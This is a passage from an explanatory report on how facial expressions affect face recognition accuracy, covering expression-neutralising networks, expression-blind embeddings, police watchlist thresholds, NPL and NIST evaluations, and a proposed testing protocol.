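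IDEMIA counted all rejected pictures, not just those the software wrongly rejected. It assumed that the two counts would rise and fall together, but acknowledged that a picture can break the quality rules and still allow successful recognition. Limited variation between demographic groups is a new criterion for choosing algorithms for OFIQ 2.0, according to Busch.

### When nobody can ask for another photograph

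Travellers at a border gate can be asked to close their mouths and try again, but people filmed by a surveillance camera can't, and those it is most important to recognise may be making a face on purpose. If the system discards pictures with low neutrality scores, it never compares these people's faces with the watchlist, so they evade recognition.

Discarding pictures of faces with strong expressions can lower the reported error rate even when the system misses more people. Suppose 100 people on a watchlist walk past a camera. Ninety have ordinary expressions, and the system misses two of them. The other ten grimace, and it misses eight. Its false non-match rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. If a quality check discards all ten grimacing faces, the rate among the remaining comparisons falls to 2 out of 90, or 2.2%, but the system has missed 12 people instead of 10. The discarded pictures count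 as failures to acquire, which the false non-match rate excludes.

A surveillance system can still use neutrality scores to choose the best of several frames. This helps if the person relaxes their face for a moment, but not if they grimace in every frame. In that case, the operator has to try to correct for the grimace.

### Turning a picture neutral

One approach is to edit the expression out of the photograph before computing its embedding. Song, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Geometry Guided Adversarial Facial Expression Synthesis*, trained two networks together, one to make an expressive face neutral and the other to add an expression to a neutral face. Each network takes the photograph and a map of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, that describes the expression to remove or add.

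Four losses guide the training:

- The adversarial loss rewards pictures that another network cannot tell from real ones.
- The pixel loss compares the edited face with a real neutral photograph of the same person.
- The cycle loss compares the original picture with the result of removing its expression and putting it back.
- The identity loss compares the features that a recognition model extracts before and after the edit.

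The pixel and identity losses pull in different directions. If I is the expressive picture, G(I) is its neutral version and F is the recognition model, the identity loss is the average of

|F(I) − F(G(I))|

where the bars add up the differences between the two lists of features. This loss is zero when the edit leaves the features unchanged. But if the expression has already moved those features away from the enrolled record, leaving them unchanged doesn't bring them back. The pixel loss pushes the picture towards the person's real neutral face, and the identity loss limits how far the editor can stray from the original. Too little weight on identity could produce a convincing neutral face that belongs to nobody, while too much would preserve the error that the edit is meant to remove.

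Song and colleagues found that neutral versions matched better than the original pictures, especially at low false match rates. Neutral versions made without the identity loss matched slightly worse than the originals. The evidence comes from small laboratory collections. In one, CK+, the researchers trained on 100 people and tested on 23, and each person's neutral and expressive pictures came from the same short film. Matching against an enrolled photograph taken years earlier in different light would be harder. Recent recognition models also make fewer errors on posed expressions, so correcting the expression can help them less.

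### Invented details

Expression-editing software must invent whatever the expression hides. If a person has one eye shut, the picture doesn't show that eye's iris or the shape of its open lids, so the network fills them in from what it learned about other faces. Merkle and colleagues describe the same problem with software that turns a side view into a frontal one. The hidden parts are guesses, and the result may not resemble the person.

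Such corrections can make recognition worse. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) compared its own recognition model with FFWM, which turns faces to the front before recognising them. On a test that matches frontal and profile photographs, FFWM did significantly worse than a version of the paper's model without any such step. The paper suggests that FFWM had adapted too closely to Multi-PIE. An editor trained on a few posed expressions could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar grimace.

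Networks that edit expressions differ in how well they preserve identity. *Explicit Facial Expression Transfer via Fine-Grained Representations* (2019) changed people's expressions and used two recognition models to check who the edited faces resembled. The paper's own network preserved identity almost as well as real photographs did. Another network, HomoInterpGAN, transferred the expression successfully but significantly changed the person's identity.

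Invented details could also increase false matches. If the editor gives many people the same typical eyes and mouth, their embeddings move closer together. As a hypothetical example, suppose editing raises the average cosine similarity between different people from 0.08, the value Rubab and colleagues measured for ArcFace, to 0.18 without changing the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of pairs of different people that reach a threshold of 0.50 rises from about one in 4,000 to one in 260. A test of neutralised pictures therefore has to include pairs of different people, with both faces edited if the system would edit both in use.

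### Separating identity from expression in 3D

A 3D scan records the shape of the face directly, so removing an expression from it depends less on guesses from shadows and creases. In *Disentangled Face Identity Representations for joint 3D Face Recognition and Expression Neutralisation*, Kacem, Cherenkova and Aouada (2021) trained a system to remove the expression from such a scan and identify the person at the same time.

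The first network compresses the 3D face to 25 numbers. A second changes those numbers into the ones that the same person's neutral face should produce. One network then rebuilds a neutral 3D face from the new numbers, and another uses them to compute features for identifying the person. The training data contained an expressive face and a neutral face for each person, so the system could learn what to change.

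Kacem and colleagues tested recognition on people who were not in the training data. They enrolled each person's neutral face and used the expressive faces to search for matches. The baseline was an existing 3D network that they had retrained to produce neutral faces.

| Collection | People in the collection | Rank-1 rate, baseline | Rank-1 rate, new system | Average error of the neutral face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
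| FaceWareHouse | 150 | 90.48% | 92.34% | 3.07 mm |
| FaceScape | 938 | 95.64% | 99.88% | 2.02 mm |

The gains are real, but the searches were easy because the test included only 30% of the people in each collection, about 45 in FaceWareHouse and 281 in FaceScape. The rank-1 rate also does not measure how many strangers would pass a fixed threshold. The baseline was another 3D method, so the experiment does not show that the system would beat a good recognition model working from ordinary photographs.

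The reconstructed faces were not exact, and some wrinkles came out poorly on FaceWareHouse and on a third collection of only 12 people. Errors of two or three millimetres can matter, because two people's lips or noses may differ by no more than that. The system did best on FaceScape, which Kacem and colleagues attribute to the larger number of people in its training data. Another method had an error of only 1.83 mm on FaceWareHouse after its developers added 10,000 artificial faces to the training set.

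The main practical drawback is the need for a 3D scan, since most surveillance footage and old police photographs are flat images. An operator could estimate a 3D face from a flat image, as NeutrEx does, but the estimate would again include guesses about the person's shape.

### Training the embedding to ignore expression

An operator can also try to remove expression from the embedding instead of editing the face. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues tested two ways to do this in *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020). To protect privacy, they wanted to stop people from using a recognition system's stored embeddings to infer emotions.

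The researchers first measured how much information about expression an ordinary ResNet-50 embedding contained. A classifier trained on the embeddings correctly identified which of six expressions a face showed 88.1% of the time. With only a random tenth of the numbers in each embedding, a classifier was still right about 70% of the time. Information about expression is spread through the whole embedding, so deleting a few of the numbers will not remove it.

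The method called SensitiveNets leaves the recognition network unchanged and adds a small network that transforms its embeddings. Training uses three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. One part of the loss keeps the pictures of the same person closer together than the pictures of different people. Another part penalises each picture by

log(1 + |0.9 − p|)

where p is the probability that an expression classifier assigns to "neutral". If p is 0.9, the penalty is zero. If the classifier recognises a smile and p is only 0.1, the penalty is log 1.8, or about 0.59. Training therefore favours embeddings that look neutral whatever the face is doing. The researchers retrain the classifier as they go, so that it keeps looking for any traces of expression that remain.

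The second method, Learning not to Learn, retrains the recognition network itself and penalizes any information that the embedding shares with expression labels. The table shows classifier accuracy before and after each method.

| Task | Original embedding | SensitiveNets | Learning not to Learn | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two pictures show one person | 96.8% | 96.3% | 59.4% | 50% |
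| Naming the expression, neural network | 88.1% | 59.6% | 41.6% | 16.7% |
| Naming the expression, support vector machine | 88.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The paper's conclusion that verification accuracy fell by less than 2% is true only of SensitiveNets. Learning not to Learn removed more of the expression information but left the embedding almost useless for recognising people. SensitiveNets left enough expression information for a neural network to name the expression more than half the time, although a support vector machine could only guess.

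Incomplete removal could still help recognition, because the match score depends on how much of the embedding's length the expression takes up. In the earlier example of two pictures with unrelated expressions, expression took up 20% of the squared length and the cosine was 0.80. If a transformation halves the length of the expression part, its squared length falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and the cosine becomes

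0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

A classifier could still read the expression, but it would do less damage to the match.

Peña and colleagues did not test whether this happens. They measured verification on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where most faces are neutral or smiling, rather than on pairs with very different expressions. The only effect on recognition they measured was a loss of 0.5 percentage points. A better test would compare neutral and disgusted pictures before and after the transformation, at the same false match rate.

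That false match rate could rise if the transformation removes too much. A network that learns to ignore the height of the upper lip may match a disgusted face to the same person's neutral record more easily, but it can no longer use that height to tell two people apart.

### Storing more than one expression

A system can also keep its recognition model unchanged and enrol several pictures of each person. The woman who could not get through the office door with a disgusted face could add a picture of that expression to her record. The system would compare the probe image with both pictures and keep the higher score.

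The benefit of storing several expressions for each person depends on how closely the new expression resembles a stored one. With the strongest model in the CFEE experiment, angry faces were slightly closer to the same person's sad photograph than to their neutral one, so a stored sad photograph would have helped a little. However, that experiment did not test records with several expressions, and none of the other studies discussed here measured how many false non-matches such records would prevent.

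Each extra picture gives strangers another chance to match. If a stranger has a probability f of matching any one picture, the probability of matching at least one of k pictures is at most k × f. With seven expressions and a false match rate of one in a million, this limit is seven in a million for each enrolled person. In a database of 10,000 people, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person could rise from about 1% to almost 7%. The operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but some neutral faces would then fail to match.

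The increase could be larger with a weak model. The CFEE results suggested that such models place different people's faces closer together when they share an expression. A stored picture of a disgusted face might therefore match other people's disgusted faces more often, making f higher than it would be for a neutral picture.

Averaging the stored embeddings avoids the extra comparisons, but it can make expressions left out of the average harder to match. If the woman's neutral and disgusted embeddings are 62° apart, their average is 31° from each, so either face would easily pass a 60° threshold. But suppose her surprised face is 50° from the neutral one, in a direction unrelated to disgust. Its cosine with the average is cos 50° × cos 31° ≈ 0.55, which puts it about 57° from the average, farther than the 50° from her neutral face.

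An employer can ask staff to pose for several pictures, but police may have only one photograph of a wanted person. Software like Song and colleagues' could generate other expressions from that photograph, although the teeth and wrinkles it adds might not match the person's own. The wanted person could also make an expression that nobody thought to store, such as puffed cheeks with one eye shut. The extra pictures would then help only if one of them resembled that expression.

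## What expression does to reliability in everyday use

Operators would not need these corrections if expression rarely caused failures in practice. This is hard to judge from the usual error figures because they average over all the expressions people make.

### What an average leaves out

If pₑ is the share of genuine pairs in which the probe image shows expression e, and rₑ is the false non-match rate for those pairs, then

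overall false non-match rate = Σₑ pₑ · rₑ

Suppose 95.6% of probe images show neutral or smiling faces, which fail 0.1% of the time, and the other 4.4% show harder expressions, which fail 5% of the time. These figures are invented. The overall rate is

0.956 × 0.1% + 0.044 × 5% ≈ 0.32%

At an overall failure rate of 0.32%, about 32 of 10,000 people would fail, and 22 of them would be among the 440 with harder expressions. That group fails fifty times as often as the rest, which a buyer who sees only the overall rate would not know.

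The average error rate also depends on what share of the test images show harder expressions. The same system would have an overall rate of 0.15% if 1% of the images did, and 1.08% if 20% did. A supplier could therefore appear to halve its error rate by testing on more neutral photographs. For someone who pulls a face on purpose, the relevant rate is at least 5%, about 16 times the average.

### Phones and border gates

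When a phone fails to recognise its owner, nobody benefits, and the owner can relax their face and try again or enter a passcode. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) likewise describes a missed match in access control as an inconvenience that makes someone retry or prove who they are another way.

A retry helps only if the cause of the failure has gone. In the invented case, if someone laughs during the first attempt and looks neutral during the second, the chance of failing both is 5% × 0.1%, or one in 20,000. Retries also give a thief more chances, so allowing three attempts can almost triple the risk of a false match. The manufacturer has to allow for this when it sets the threshold, which the owner usually cannot change.

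At a border gate, a genuine traveller whom the system fails to match loses some time and goes to an officer. Someone travelling on another person's passport needs a match, so a grimace would work against them. Busch's 2025 talk, *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, called the gates "semi-supervised" because travellers serve themselves, which speeds up the queue, but staff are nearby.

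The authorities that run the gates choose a threshold to meet a security target. Lowering it to admit more travellers with expressive faces would also admit more impostors. A better model could tolerate more variation at the same false match rate, but according to Busch, such systems are also more vulnerable to morphs, which are passport photographs blended from two people's faces so that both can use the passport. A model that matches a traveller's face despite a raised lip may also match a traveller to a morph despite some of the differences between them.

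A missed match can benefit a visa applicant. NIST gives the example of a person who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. But staff usually supervise the photograph and can reject one with an obvious grimace.

### Live watchlists

A wanted person benefits directly when a police camera fails to recognize them. Nobody asks them to try again, so their only remaining risk is being recognized in another frame or by another camera.

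The police force chooses the threshold. Essex Police (2026) say that two studies of their software at a range of thresholds helped them decide. London's Metropolitan Police publish the threshold for every deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). It was 0.64 each time between 6 January and 16 October, usually with 17,000 to 19,000 images on the watchlist. The entries total about 4.6 million faces and 17 confirmed false alerts.

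On 31 August, cameras in Kensington Park Road scanned about 59,000 faces and raised 43 alerts, of which officers confirmed 42 as correct. That is a very low rate of false alerts, but the record does not include wanted people whom the system missed, so the share of them that the system caught can't be calculated.

A trial by the British Transport Police shows the same gap. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. The campaign group calls the trial a failure. The figures are consistent with that, but also with nobody on the watchlist having passed the cameras.

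Testers can count misses only if they know who walked past, so the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, used volunteers to test Corsight's Apollo 4, the software that Essex Police use. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, the software found 89% of the people it should have found, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It wrongly matched 0.017% of the others, or about one in 5,700. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the official summary, says that NPL designed the test to reveal differences by ethnicity, age and gender. The summary does not mention expression, so readers can't tell how many of the missed 11% were talking, squinting or laughing.

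Results on the street can differ from those in the test. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces after resuming deployments in April 2026 and had no false matches, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the rate NPL measured for the larger watchlist, we would expect about 60. A stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist could explain the difference. If the threshold was stricter, the system would also have missed more people than in the test.

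### The price of a lower threshold

A police force could catch more grimacing people by lowering its match threshold, but it would also get more false alerts. If 20,000 people walk past a camera and the system compares each of them once with 18,000 watchlist images, it makes 360 million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a billion, the expected number of false alerts is 0.36. If a lower threshold raises the rate to one in ten million, the expected number is 36.

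Now suppose 20 people on the watchlist are in the crowd, one of them with a strong expression. The lower threshold cuts the chance of missing that person from 50% to 20%, and the chance of missing each of the others from 10% to 5%. On average, the system finds

1 × 0.30 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.25

more wanted people, of whom only 0.3 had a strong expression. In exchange, officers have to deal with about 36 more false alerts. These rates are invented, but the imbalance is typical of large watchlists, because nearly everyone who passes is not on the list.

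Shortening the watchlist reduces the number of false alerts that a lower threshold produces. With 1,800 images, the expected number in the example falls from 36 to 3.6. NPL found a similar effect in its Corsight test, where the shorter watchlist cut false matches from 0.017% to 0.002% while the share of people found stayed at 89%.

The extra false alerts may not affect everyone equally. Computer Weekly reports that when NPL tested NeoFace, the Metropolitan Police's software, false matches rose at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and Black people were falsely matched more often than Asian or white people.

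A more selective approach would lower the threshold only for faces with strong expressions. NIST points out that systems normally use one fixed threshold because they can't adjust it to the person in the picture. Software that scores expressions could make this possible, but an impostor could then pull a face to get the more lenient threshold.

### Police searches of still photographs

NPL comments that a missed recognition generally has little impact on the person in the photograph, whom police treat as if they had no record. A guilty person benefits from this, because a suspect whose photograph does not match may avoid further inquiries.

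This kind of search has more human checks than a live watchlist. More than one officer typically reviews the candidates, and police can search with another picture if they have one. An officer who photographs someone with a phone and searches on the spot can take a second picture.

A threshold removes some of that protection, because reviewers see only the candidates above it. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the trade-off for the Cognitec software used in the UK's Police National Database. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people without one.

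| Threshold | Searches that missed the right person | Searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Each time the threshold is lowered, searches find fewer additional people, and more of them return only wrong people. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and half the people they are looking for are in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds eight more of them and adds about 12 searches that return only wrong people. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds one or two more and adds almost 100 such searches. If the last few missed pictures are the ones with strong expressions, finding them also adds the most such searches for each person found.

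The averages in this table don't show differences between groups, just as an overall miss rate doesn't show differences between expressions. At a threshold of 0.80, searches returned a wrong person for 9.9% of Black women, 0.4% of Black men and 0.1% of white women. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold the database now uses.

IDEMIA's software, which the Home Office has chosen for a new national service, did better on the same photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), it ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong person was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores would have given no false matches and no missed matches.

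### What NIST's tests cover

NIST runs the largest public comparison of face recognition software, and suppliers still use its results to advertise. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest one-to-many results. According to another supplier, Neurotechnology, NIST was reporting six scenarios for one-to-one comparisons as of 19 October (*FRTE 1:1 Verification*).

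Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes NIST's test scenarios, which compare police mugshots, some taken at least 12 years apart, and various combinations of visa, border and kiosk photographs, including visa pictures with the head turned. NIST also breaks down its one-to-many results by sex and region of birth. None of these scenarios or breakdowns is based on expression.

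For its demographic comparison, NIST searches with 858,098 photographs from application offices, where staff use a dedicated camera, good lighting and a uniform pose, so most of the faces are probably close to neutral. The software compares them with pictures from border crossings, which are of medium quality and probably include more people who are talking, tired or squinting. Nearly everyone in both sets was presumably cooperating.

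Good results on border photographs therefore show that software copes with mild, everyday variation, but not how it copes with disgust or a scream, which could be too rare to affect the overall error rate. For example, software from the company Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 entries in the comparison of border photographs, missing 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. Those errors could be spread evenly over all faces or concentrated in a few conditions where the software fails very often.

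The software in NIST's tests may also differ from the version a customer uses. NIST (2020) described the algorithms in its one-to-many test as prototypes from the suppliers' research laboratories.

### Is the remaining risk small?

NPL's test of the IDEMIA software is good evidence that face recognition copes with everyday expressions. The test included 1,015 selfies in which participants did not have to look neutral, and the software found the right person every time. The gap between the scores for correct and wrong matches suggests that many faces could have changed further and still matched. The strongest model in the CFEE experiment also coped well with posed expressions. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed the best systems' remaining errors largely to ageing, injuries and poor image quality. Most people who want to be recognised can also try again if the first attempt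 fails.

However, a perfect score on selfies says little about rare expressions. People tend to smile in selfies, and NPL did not record which expressions its participants made. Suppose 4.4% of the selfies, or about 45, showed harder expressions. If the software failed on 5% of such faces, the chance of seeing no failures among 45 independent pictures would be

0.95^45 ≈ 10%

A perfect result would therefore be unlikely but not remarkable, even if these faces failed fifty times as often as the rest.

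The photographs were also better than many that police use. They had to be in focus and show the whole face with open eyes, which would exclude some of the grimaces an evader might try. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that pictures in real investigations often come from security cameras or crime scenes. An expression that doesn't prevent a match in a sharp selfie might prevent one in a small, blurred picture taken from above.

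Experts on image quality still consider expression a problem. Busch writes in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* that non-neutral expressions strongly affect accuracy in many systems.

This evidence suggests that an operator can expect few failures when cooperative people use a strong system with a good camera. It does not support the same expectation for a live watchlist. In NPL's Corsight test, people who were not trying to hide went unrecognised 11% of the time, and nobody has published results for live watchlists when people grimace on purpose.

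### How to test for expression

NPL's method would be a good starting point. It used volunteers whose identities were known, a large set of reference images and a range of thresholds. It also counted a picture as a miss if the software could extract no features from it, so an expression that prevented this would still have raised the error rate. But NPL sometimes helped the software. In the Cognitec test, it marked the position of the eyes by hand for 28 images whose first results looked odd. A test of expression should report results without such help, because nobody can provide it in a live search.

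Each participant would need at least two neutral photographs taken on different days, to show how much scores vary without a change of expression. They would also need pictures of the six basic expressions, of everyday movements such as talking, yawning and squinting, and of extreme faces such as a scream or puffed cheeks with one eye shut. In addition to the posed expressions, videos and jokes could prompt spontaneous ones.

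Testers should set the threshold on ordinary faces, at the false match rate the operator intends to use, and use that same threshold for every expression. They should measure false matches as well as misses, and include comparisons between different people making the same face.

Testing a live system would require more than still photographs. The same people should walk past a camera several times, with a relaxed face and with each expression, while testers count the walks that end without an alert. Some participants should try to evade recognition. They could practise on a different face recognition program and choose the grimace that worked best. The testers would then record that grimace again, so that a lucky practice score did not inflate the result.

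The number of participants limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. If each of NPL's 401 participants made a disgusted face once and the software recognised them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/401, or about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. That result would rule out the 5% failure rate in the invented case, which would produce about 20 failures. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 people and no failures.

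They could report the result with a measure that NIST already uses to compare demographic groups, which divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Equal rates give 1. For the two groups in the invented case, the result is

5 / √(0.1 × 5) ≈ 7.1

Published next to the overall rate of 0.32%, that number would warn a buyer to ask which faces the system was missing.
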